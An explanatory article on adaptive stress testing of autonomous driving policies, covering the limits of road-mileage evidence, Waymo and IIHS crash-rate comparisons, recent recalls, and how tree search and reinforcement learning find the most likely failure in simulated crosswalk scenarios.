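# Accelerated adversarial simulation for finding failures in autonomous driving policies

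## What is being tested, and what counts as a failure?

Accelerated adversarial simulation tests the software that drives an autonomous vehicle. The software controls a simulated vehicle while a second program, the adversary, introduces problems, such as a sensor reading that places a pedestrian half a metre from where she is, or a car ahead that brakes without warning. Competent driving software handles nearly all such problems, so thousands of random trials may produce no crashes. The adversary therefore searches for problems that lead to a crash, and a probability model of how common each kind of problem is keeps the crashes plausible. The idea came from aviation and was first applied to cars in 2018.

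### The parts of a driving system

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical driving system as a chain of modules. Perception takes in sensor data, typically from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and produces a list of objects with positions and velocities. A tracker links the detections of each object over time and smooths out jitter; many descriptions count it as part of perception. Prediction forecasts where the objects will be over the next several seconds. Planning picks a trajectory for the vehicle, and control converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands.

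Newer systems blur these boundaries. A perception module can score well on detection and still make the errors that matter most for planning. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, presents end-to-end driving as the response to this problem. In this approach, engineers train the stages together, with the final driving behaviour as the target. Such systems still have internal structure. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and passes on both recognisable objects and learned numerical summaries.

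The *driving policy* is the software that turns what the vehicle senses into steering, braking and acceleration. In an end-to-end system, that is more or less the whole network. In a modular system, the tester has to choose which modules to test, and that choice determines what a failure can reveal. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) kept the sensors and tracker as separate modules and tested only the model that picks the car's acceleration. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planner of a commercial truck by shifting the nearest vehicle's position in the planner's input. A crash in such a test shows that the planner cannot cope with a certain position error, but not whether the real perception software ever makes that error.

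### One run, step by step

The running example is the crosswalk test of Koren and colleagues. A car with a target speed of 25 miles per hour approaches a crosswalk on an otherwise empty two-lane road, and a pedestrian is about to cross. Simulated time advances in small steps, and each step goes as follows.

1. The adversary picks a *disturbance*, which is anything the test changes during a run. Here it consists of six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and the errors in her measured position and velocity, two numbers each.
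2. The simulator moves the pedestrian, and the sensor model adds the chosen errors to her true position and velocity.
3. The tracker filters these measurements and hands the result to the driving policy, which picks an acceleration for the car.
4. The simulator moves the car, checks for a collision and computes how likely the disturbance was.

The run ends when there is a collision or the time limit expires. The simulation is *closed loop*, meaning that the car's movement in one step changes what its sensors detect in the next. If the car brakes a little earlier, the gap to the pedestrian stays wider, and a movement of hers that would have led to a crash may be harmless. A replayed recording cannot show this because it contains only what followed from the actions of the car that recorded it.

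The *disturbance model* gives the likelihood of each disturbance. Koren and colleagues used a bell curve centred on zero for each of the six numbers, so on average the pedestrian holds her course and the sensors are right, and large departures are rare. They proposed modelling the pedestrian more realistically in future work, since people's movements also depend on where the car is and whether they have noticed it. Testers can build the model from expert judgement or recorded data. Either way, every probability this kind of testing produces depends on the model, so errors in the model carry over to the results.

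### Defining the failure event

The tester defines the *failure event*, usually a collision, before the search begins. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) phrases the requirement as a safety property, a statement that some bad event never happens. The search methods look for concrete counterexamples, so they need requirements that a finite run can refute. A run in which the car hits the pedestrian refutes "the car never hits a pedestrian", but no finite run can refute "the car eventually gets past the crosswalk", because the car might still do so later.

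The results depend on which events the tester counts as failures. Koren and colleagues counted every collision, including some that were the pedestrian's fault and gave the car's designer nothing to repair. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts a collision only if the tested vehicle is at fault, but it also counts leaving the drivable area. A tester could count near misses too. In one set of 300 truck simulations, Warner and colleagues recorded nine collisions and ten further runs in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding. Counting those near misses would have raised the number of failures from nine to 19.

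### Testing without looking inside

All of this treats the driving policy as a *black box*. The tester supplies inputs and records outputs without access to the internals, so the method needs only a working simulator. White-box analysis instead uses a mathematical description of the system and can in principle prove that no failure exists. Such proofs have succeeded for small neural networks, but Corso and colleagues judge networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for them.

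Black-box testing cannot guarantee that a policy is safe. If a search finds no failures, the policy may be safe, or the search may have been too short or looked in the wrong places. Stanford AI Lab's *Black-Box Safety Validation* lists how much confidence to place in such a result as one of the field's unsolved problems. Black-box testing does have a commercial advantage, because a company can let outsiders test its software without showing them the code. Warner and colleagues connected their search programs to a truck planner by passing messages, without changing the planner.

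An adversary that cannot inspect the driving policy (a black-box setting) may still receive the exact position of every car and pedestrian from the simulator, which makes its choices much better informed.

### The adversary's decision problem

A crash usually takes a sequence of disturbances, each of which changes what effect the next can have. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the standard model for such sequential choices, and it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action (the Markov property). In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the decision maker must choose based on the incomplete or noisy observations of the state it has received so far. In these tests, the decision maker is the adversary, and the driving policy is a fixed part of the adversary's environment.

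| Element | General meaning | In the crosswalk test |
|---|---|---|
| State, $s$ | Everything that bears on what happens next | Positions and velocities of car and pedestrian, plus the tracker's running estimate |
| Action, $a$ | What the decision maker chooses | The disturbance |
| Transition, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ | The probability of each next state $s'$ | One step of the simulator, driving policy included |
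| Reward, $R(s, a)$ | A number that scores each step | Higher for a collision, and for likely disturbances on the way to it |
| Observation, $o$ (POMDP only) | What the decision maker receives in place of the state | For example, only whether the car has hit the pedestrian and how close it came |

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, add a fifth element to the MDP, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. They set it to 1, so later rewards count in full; every run ends after a limited number of steps anyway.

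The tracker's estimate, in the first row, is part of the state because the tracker smooths measurements over time. Two moments with identical positions and speeds can therefore lead to different braking if the earlier measurements differed. An adversary that receives only positions and speeds lacks part of the state, so strictly speaking it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The car also has incomplete information, since it receives only noisy measurements of the pedestrian's position. Commercial software often keeps much more internal memory than a tracker does. Lee and colleagues handle the hidden state by using a list of the adversary's past choices in its place. This works if the adversary controls every random element of the simulator, because the same choices from the same start then always lead to the same state.

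*Reinforcement learning* is a family of algorithms that solve such problems by trial and error. The algorithm runs many simulated episodes and adds up the rewards in each. Many versions keep an estimate, written $Q(s,a)$, of the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as possible from then on. They usually pick actions with high estimates but sometimes try others, because the early estimates rest on few runs and may be wrong. Other versions adjust a neural network that maps states directly to actions. All of them need only a simulator to sample from, not equations for how the car or the pedestrian moves, so they suit a black box. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely path to a failure.

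### Three tasks with three different answers

"Finding failures" can mean several things. Write $x$ for the whole sequence of disturbances in a run and $p(x)$ for its probability under the disturbance model. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks:

- *Falsification* looks for any $x$ that causes a failure.
- *Most-likely-failure analysis* looks for the $x$ with the largest $p(x)$ among those that cause a failure.
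- *Failure probability estimation* computes the chance that a run ends in failure. Where the possible sequences can be listed, that is the sum of $p(x)$ over all those that cause one.

Suppose exactly three sequences of events make the car at the crosswalk hit the pedestrian. In path A, which happens in 1 run out of 100,000, she sprints into the road just as the sensors misjudge her position. In path B, which happens in 40 runs out of 100,000, she steps briskly off the kerb, where the driving policy ignores people. In path C, which happens in 30 runs out of 100,000, she stops halfway and turns back.

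Falsification succeeds if it finds any of the three failure paths, so a search can stop at path A even though A accounts for only one failure in 71. The most likely failure is B. The total failure probability is 1 + 40 + 30 = 71 in 100,000, and knowing B alone isn't enough to calculate it.

The tasks can even rank the same two policies differently. For example, engineers could compare the original policy with a version in which they have repaired B, and with a rival that fails along only one path, at a rate of 50 in 100,000.

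| Driving policy | Does it fail at all? | Most likely failure (per 100,000 runs) | Failure probability (per 100,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 40 | 71 |
| Original with B repaired | Yes | 30 | 31 |
| Rival | Yes | 50 | 50 |

The rival crashes less often than the original, but its most likely failure is more probable than the original's. The repair more than halves the failure probability but makes the most likely failure only a quarter less likely. Falsification gives the same result as before the repair, because failures are still possible.

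Monte Carlo simulation, which draws disturbances at random from the disturbance model, would work for all three tasks if failures were common. In the toy case it needs about 1,400 runs on average to produce one crash and 100,000 to produce path A, and a good driving policy fails far more rarely than the toy policy. The faster methods are more specialised, with AST handling the second task and importance sampling the third. Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are more common, then reweights the results. Some recent work targets the whole *failure distribution*, which is the disturbance model restricted to the sequences that cause a failure and rescaled to sum to one. In the toy case, that distribution assigns 56% to path B, 42% to path C and a little over 1% to path A.

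### From aircraft to cars

AST began with aircraft collision avoidance. Large transport aircraft carry a system called TCAS, in operation since 1993, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In the 2010s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing a successor, ACAS X, whose designers had modelled the problem as a POMDP. The agreed failure event was the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Testers could estimate the risk from 1.5 million simulated encounters, but random simulation produced too few examples for them to study.

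In September 2015, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues described a search for near collisions between simulated aircraft in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*. The FAA gave them a prototype collision avoidance system as a compiled program, which they could run but not inspect. Their adversary controlled the simulator's random numbers, and through them the manoeuvres that the pilots intended to fly. The search found a near collision in 18% of the two-aircraft encounters it examined and in 25% of the three-aircraft encounters. It found many more near collisions than random sampling did in the same computing time.

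Those percentages measure how often the search succeeded. They are not accident rates, because the encounters started from positions already likely to lead to trouble and the adversary then pushed them further. In one case, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond to the first instruction, and the paper gives that path a likelihood of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$. This value is a probability density, because accelerations and turn rates vary continuously. It can be used to rank one path against another, but it is not the chance of the event. Unlike the toy numbers, densities of single paths cannot be added up to get a failure probability.

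Some of the failures the search found were real. With three aircraft, the system could instruct all of them to climb at the same rate, so they kept converging. The ACAS X developers recognised this as a known flaw in how aircraft coordinate in pairs. Other findings were partly artefacts of the simulator. Sudden vertical manoeuvres towards another aircraft came up too readily because the simulated pilots never received the early traffic alerts that real pilots get.

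Koren and colleagues applied the method to cars in the crosswalk test, presented at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in 2018. The adversary controlled the pedestrian's acceleration instead of the pilots' manoeuvres. It also controlled sensor errors, which the aircraft study had left out by assuming noiseless sensors. Failure was harder to define for cars because fault matters. When two aircraft come inside the 500-foot and 100-foot limits, they have failed to keep apart whoever caused it, but a collision at a crosswalk may be the fault of the car or of the pedestrian. A tester who wants only collisions that are the car's fault needs a formal rule for assigning fault.

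## What can road testing show, and what does it miss?

The direct way to measure a driving policy's safety is to let it drive on real roads and count the crashes. This is difficult because even human drivers seldom have serious crashes. Traffic killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, so the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far an autonomous vehicle would have to drive to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. They concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. Fleets have since grown so much that their conclusion about injuries is out of date, at least for a service already on the road.

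### How many miles bound a failure rate

Let $F$ be the chance that a vehicle fails in any one mile. Assume that this chance is the same for every mile and that one mile's outcome does not affect another's. The vehicle then completes $n$ miles without a failure with probability $(1-F)^n$. This probability shrinks as $n$ grows, so a long clean record is hard to reconcile with a high failure rate. For 95% confidence, the tester picks the distance at which a vehicle with rate $F$ would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

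$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-F)$ is almost exactly $-F$ when $F$ is small, and $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$. For deaths, $F$ is 1.09 in 100 million, which gives 275 million miles. By the same rule, after $n$ miles without a failure, the tester can claim a failure rate of at most $3/n$. After ten million miles without a death, the tester can therefore claim a rate of at most 30 deaths per 100 million miles, which is more than 27 times the human rate.

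The 3 depends on the confidence level. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes accepts for individual components, it falls to 0.69 and the required distance falls to 64 million miles. At 99%, it rises to 4.6 and the distance rises to 422 million. The 3 also assumes that no deaths occur during the test. One death raises it to 4.7, and the vehicle then needs about 435 million miles to support the original claim.

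Because $F$ is in the denominator, testing for frequent events takes far fewer miles. Human drivers have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a vehicle that crashes as often as they do will probably crash within its first one or two million miles. Driving 1.6 million miles without a crash is enough to rule out a crash rate higher than the human one.

A clean record is the most favourable case, but it only gives an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, the tester has to observe failures. With $x$ failures, the margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ times the estimate, so a 20% margin takes 96 failures. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock's figures show that it takes even more driving to demonstrate that a vehicle is 20% safer than human drivers.

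| What the driving should show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

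The last row allows for a one-in-five chance that the test misses a real improvement. If the improvement is only 5%, the distance needed to show it in the death rate rises to 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars, more than any company had at the time, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Those cars would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion.

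### The record by 2026

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, now runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In August 2026 it reported more than 200 million driverless miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). Its safety page gives a more exact count of 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

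That is nearly the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars match human drivers' death rate. RAND's calculation requires those miles to be free of deaths, and Waymo's page counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries. The software also changed while the cars were driving those miles.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. (The 94% in many press accounts comes from the same comparison three months earlier, when Waymo (2026) had data for 220 million miles.) The published figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had over 1,000, and about three serious ones where they would have had 58. A count of three is consistent with a true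 average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction in serious crashes could be as low as 85% or as high as 99%. Even an 85% reduction is large, and would take fewer miles to detect than the 20% difference in the table.

Such comparisons depend on what counts as a crash. Human drivers don't report many of their crashes, while companies have had to report even very minor contact. Waymo therefore raises the human injury figure to account for injury crashes not reported to the police, which one federal estimate puts at 32%. It also weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Waymo acknowledges that no comparison is perfect.

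Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, started with 1,692 incident reports that companies had filed with the federal government for July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped those that happened off public roads, with the automation switched off, or without a real crash, such as a car running over small debris. They read the written account of each of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. The answer was yes or maybe for 159, and 64 of these involved a Waymo vehicle with no human driver.

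Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. IIHS's announcement, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also gives 68%. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* is wrong to give the reduction as roughly 65% and to date it to last year.

The study's results become less certain as the events become rarer:

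| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Waymo rate divided by human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | none |

The cyclist row is compatible with Waymo's cars being much safer or much more dangerous than human drivers. The zero in the last row is only weak evidence that they are safer. Human drivers on these roads are involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting every driver in each crash. A fleet with the same rate would average about 1.1 in 50 million miles, and would have none about one time in three. By the 3-divided-by-$n$ rule, the rate for Waymo's cars could still be as high as 6 per 100 million miles.

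IIHS found an injury reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's 82%. The agreement is reassuring because the two teams handled unreported crashes differently, although both relied on the same company reports and on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Part of the injury reduction is due to the Waymo vehicle being empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which left fewer people to hurt. The figures for human drivers also cover whole urban areas, including places where Waymo did not drive. The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

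None of this can be extended to other companies. They do not publish enough mileage data for anyone to calculate a crash rate, and Engadget reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their Austin launch.

### Failures that turned up on the road

While Waymo's crash rate stayed low, its cars sometimes failed to stop for school buses, a serious mistake that hardly affects a crash rate. US drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had not stopped for one. NHTSA estimated in its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that 2,000 vehicles had the same driving system.

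The Austin school district counted 19 violations since the school year began in which Waymo cars failed to stop for school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models due to possibly not stopping for school buses* (2025). In one, according to the district's account in Government Technology, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district also complained that Waymo's software updates were not fixing the problem. Waymo recalled the software. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), covers versions from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release and records no collisions.

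Two more recalls followed in 2026. On 20 April an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mile-per-hour limit came to an impassable flooded stretch, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA (2026) summarised the fault in a letter to the company: the software might slow the car and then drive it into the standing water. That recall covered 3,791 driving systems.

In June, Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026) because its cars could drive at speed through freeway construction zones, including zones closed to traffic. The recall covered 3,871 systems (NHTSA, 2026). Neither of the crash comparisons above could have warned of this, because both leave out freeways, and Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the years that Teoh and colleagues studied.

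Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to recognise smoke. Engadget reports that one of them had driven into an active emergency.

Test drivers have been hurt as well. According to Engadget's summary, a September 2026 TechCrunch investigation of records from the US workplace safety agency found dozens of injuries in 2025 among people supervising Waymo and Zoox cars, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. The agency requires companies to report only some injuries, so the records can't be used to calculate a reliable injury rate. But they do show that a policy can injure people without hitting anything. A test that counts only collisions as failure events would miss these injuries.

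The mileage arithmetic assumes that each mile's outcome is independent of the others, and the recalls also cast doubt on that. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a single fault can appear in all of them. The 19 violations in Austin look more like one repeated fault than 19 unrelated ones. Engadget reported that one system malfunction in Wuhan, China, left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the road. When failures cluster like this, a clean record may only mean that the fleet has not yet encountered the situation that triggers the fault, and in that case the 3-divided-by-$n$ limit is too optimistic.

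Road testing has one advantage over any simulator, because problems can occur on the road that nobody has thought of. The adversary in the crosswalk test controls only the pedestrian and the sensor errors, so it will never produce a flooded street, however long it searches. Engineers can add floodwater to a simulator and vary its depth and position, but only once they know that it causes trouble, and in these cases they learned that from driving on real roads.

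### A new version starts with little evidence

The formula assumes one failure rate for the whole distance, but a software change can alter that rate, so strictly speaking the mile count should restart after each change. The school bus fault lasted 11 weeks, from one release to another. Waymo has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, which comes to about 44 million miles in 11 weeks. Without a single death, that distance would put an upper bound of about 7 per 100 million miles on the death rate, more than six times the human rate. Driving 275 million miles on one version would take well over a year at that pace.

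Starting from zero after an update is too strict, since most of the software usually stays the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher on a system safety mailing list objected more broadly that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except how far it has driven. Nobody would build one without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already have.

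As a made-up example, suppose a new version is either very good, with a tenth of the human death rate, or bad, with three times that rate. The very good version has a 95% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death, and the bad one has a 19% chance. If the developers initially considered the two equally likely, a drive of that length without a death raises their confidence in the good one from 50% to 83%. If they started at 90%, their confidence rises to 98%. In the second case, most of the confidence comes from the earlier evidence, and a tester who doubts that evidence has no reason to accept the 98%. The same researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence.

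Changing where the cars drive has a similar effect. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo is deploying cars to 15 US cities, while its crash comparison covers five areas. The freeway recall is an example of the problems that new surroundings can expose.

For a fleet already in service, road miles are a good measure of the average crash rate. At the rate that Teoh and colleagues found, the 96 crashes needed for 20% accuracy take 75 million miles, or about 19 weeks at Waymo's pace. That is longer than the school bus fault lasted, and the wait grows as the cars become safer. Measuring a death rate equal to that of human drivers with the same accuracy would take more than 40 years. An average over that many miles would also give little information about the single severe failures that can decide a company's future. Teoh and colleagues note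 that an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018 and that a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian who had been thrown into its path, and each crash helped to end a driverless programme.

A company deciding whether to release a new version has none of these miles for that version. It can send the version out with test drivers, but they take over when a crash seems close, and engineers must then work out what the car would have done without them. Waymo writes that finding every edge case on the road is impossible, and it relies on closed-loop simulation to test some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them on the road. In a simulator, the new version can face the same stopped school bus thousands of times before it carries a passenger, though simulated failures may not closely match real ones.

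## How does a computer search for the most likely failure?

Adaptive stress testing (AST) does not draw disturbances at random. It uses the results of earlier runs to choose better disturbances for later ones. Lee and colleagues write its goal, the most likely path to a failure, as an optimisation problem, in which $a_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the state at that step:

$$\max_{a_1,\ldots,a_T}\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure event}$$

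The product gives the probability of the whole path if the disturbances at different steps are independent. That is a strong assumption for sensors, because a sensor that misplaces a pedestrian by half a metre will often do so again a moment later. Multiplying the probabilities as if these repeated errors were independent makes a lasting error look much rarer than it is.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, give two reasons for seeking the most likely failure path. It exposes a weakness that engineers can repair, and its likelihood is an upper limit for every other failure path. The limit holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they warn that the search can settle on a path that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

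### What the simulator has to provide

The search needs only three functions from the simulator. `Initialize` resets the simulator to its starting state. `Step` takes one disturbance, advances the simulation by one time step, and returns the likelihood of that disturbance and whether a failure has occurred. In Lee and colleagues' version, it also returns the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to a failure. `IsTerminal` checks whether the run has ended, either in a failure or because time ran out. Everything else, including the driving policy, stays inside the simulator.

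Returning a likelihood can be the hardest of these requirements. Many simulators do not give the probability of a disturbance, as Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*. They first ran the simulator several times, recorded the errors in the perception software's position estimates, and fitted a probability model to those errors.

### Turning the goal into a reward

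A reinforcement learning algorithm maximises a sum of rewards, but the goal above is a product with a condition attached. Lee and colleagues connect the two with this reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(a_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance. For a path that ends in a failure, the total is

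$$G = R_E + \sum_{t} \log p(a_t \mid s_t) = R_E + \log \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid s_t)$$

because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The bonus is the same for every failing path, and a larger number always has a larger logarithm. The failing path with the highest total reward is therefore the one with the highest probability.

A small example shows why the logarithms are necessary. Suppose one crash requires three disturbances with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and another requires three with probability 0.3 each. Adding the probabilities gives 1.81 and 0.9, which ranks the first crash higher despite its 1-in-100 disturbance. Multiplying them gives 0.0081 and 0.027, so the second crash is actually over three times as probable. Adding the natural logarithms gives −4.82 and −3.61, which correctly ranks the second crash higher.

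Lee and colleagues end their derivation by incorrectly equating the sum with the product. They cite the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm is concave. Their conclusion still holds for failing paths because the logarithm is increasing, so it keeps those paths in the same order.

The search will select a run that ends in a failure only if the gap between the bonus for a failure and the penalty for a run without one is large enough. Suppose the bonus is zero and a crash needs disturbances whose log-probabilities add up to −60. An uneventful run might have a sum of −5 and a penalty of 3 for passing the pedestrian at 3 metres, which gives a total of −8. The search would then select the uneventful run, because its total is higher. Testers avoid this by making the penalty for a run without a failure very large.

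The miss distance gives the search something to improve before it has found a crash. Without it, a run that misses the pedestrian by 30 centimetres gets no more credit than one that misses her by 30 metres. Lee and colleagues measured the closest approach of the two aircraft during the run. The crosswalk tests used the distance between car and pedestrian at the end of the run, which is a poorer guide because a car that narrowly misses her and drives on ends up far away. The severity of a collision does not affect the reward.

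### Searching without seeing the state

The best next disturbance depends on the current state, but many simulators don't expose that state. Lee and colleagues work around this by using the simulator's random number generator, which produces the same series of random-looking numbers whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. At each step, the adversary picks a seed instead of a disturbance, and the simulator uses that seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model.

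A list of seeds then identifies a state. If the adversary has chosen seeds 17, 4 and 92, it can return to the resulting state by resetting the simulator and entering the same three seeds. It doesn't need access to the cars' positions or the driving policy's memory. This also saves engineers work, because setting one seed is generally easy, whereas collecting the full state of a large simulator usually means gathering it from many separate components.

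A list of past seeds does not reliably identify the simulator's state if the adversary does not control all of the randomness, for example because the driving policy sometimes brakes later when the computer is busy. Seeds also have no useful order. Seed 42 may make the pedestrian sprint while seed 43 makes her stop, so a good result with one seed doesn't help predict the result with the next. An adversary that chooses the disturbances directly can use the list of past disturbances to identify the state, and a small change in a disturbance usually has a small effect.

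### Monte Carlo tree search

The aircraft tests used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. The root is the starting state, each branch is a seed, and each node is the state reached by the seeds on the path to it.

1. From the root, the search follows branches that have scored well or that it has seldom tried.
2. When it reaches a sequence that is not in the tree, it adds a node there.
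3. It continues with random seeds until the run ends. This part is called a rollout.
4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average score of every branch it followed.

In the first step, the search picks the branch with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the branch's average score so far, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has taken the branch. The constant $c$, which Lee and colleagues set to 100, controls how much the search experiments. At a node with 100 visits, a branch that the search has taken 50 times gets a bonus of 30, and a branch it has taken twice gets 152. The neglected branch therefore wins unless its average is more than about 121 points lower.

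There are far too many seeds to try them all. The search therefore adds a new seed to a node only while the node has fewer than $kN(s)^{\alpha}$ seeds, a rule called progressive widening. With Lee and colleagues' values of 0.5 for $k$ and 0.85 for $\alpha$, a node has about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 177 after 1,000, so the search tries each seed several times and its averages are informative. The search also stores the best complete path it has found, because that path probably occurred in a rollout and the tree does not record rollouts.

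In the aircraft tests, tree search found near collisions in more encounters as Lee and colleagues gave it more computing time. Plain Monte Carlo simulation found none at any of the time limits they tried.

The random rollouts remain a weak point because most of them move away from any failure. Moss and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the disturbances in the rollouts. To keep the driving policy a black box, they gave the network the distance to a failure and how fast that distance was shrinking, instead of the state.

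### Deep reinforcement learning

Koren and colleagues added a second solver, *deep reinforcement learning*, when they adapted AST to cars. A neural network takes in the state and outputs an average disturbance. The adversary draws the actual disturbance at random from a bell curve around that average, so it keeps trying variations. After a batch of runs, the algorithm checks which disturbances led to a higher total reward than predicted from that state, and adjusts the network to make them more likely next time. The training method, trust region policy optimization, limits how much each adjustment can change the network's behaviour, because a large change based on a few lucky runs could ruin the network.

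This approach suits problems where the disturbances are continuous numbers. If the pedestrian turns slightly towards the car and the miss distance shrinks a little, the network can shift its disturbances further in that direction. Tree search with seeds can't do this, so it finds better disturbances only by chance.

The network in this first version needed information from inside the simulator, namely each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car. Tree search used only its own past seeds.

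### The crosswalk experiment

The driving policy in the crosswalk test was a modified Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that keeps a car at a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. Koren and colleagues changed it to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. A pedestrian who is crossing barely moves in the car's direction of travel, so the car normally stops for her. The policy ignores anyone who is not yet in the road. They say it is not a safe design, and they wanted to see whether the search could exploit this weakness.

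The tests used three scenarios, with distances measured from the centre of the car's lane. In scenario 1, one pedestrian starts 2 metres away and walks across at 1.4 metres per second. In scenario 2, the pedestrian starts 4 metres away. Scenario 3 adds a second pedestrian to scenario 1, who starts 5 metres away on the far side and walks towards the first.

These distances affect whether the pedestrian has to change how she walks for a crash to happen. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* places the car 35 metres from the crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second, so without braking it arrives after 3.1 seconds. In that time a pedestrian walks about 4.4 metres. In scenario 1, this takes her well past the middle of the car's lane, so she has to slow down or turn to be hit. In scenario 2, it takes her almost exactly to the middle of the lane.

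Koren and colleagues set the spread of the disturbance model's bell curves to 0.01 for sideways acceleration and to 0.1 for both acceleration in the walking direction and sensor errors. They call these values entries of the covariance matrix, which would make them variances, but write them with the usual symbol for standard deviations. If the 0.01 for sideways acceleration is a variance, the standard deviation is 0.1, ten times what it would be under the other reading.

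The rewards were zero or negative, and closer to zero was better. A collision gave a reward of zero. A run that ended without one was penalised 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at the end. At every other step the reward was $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ measures how unusual the disturbance is.

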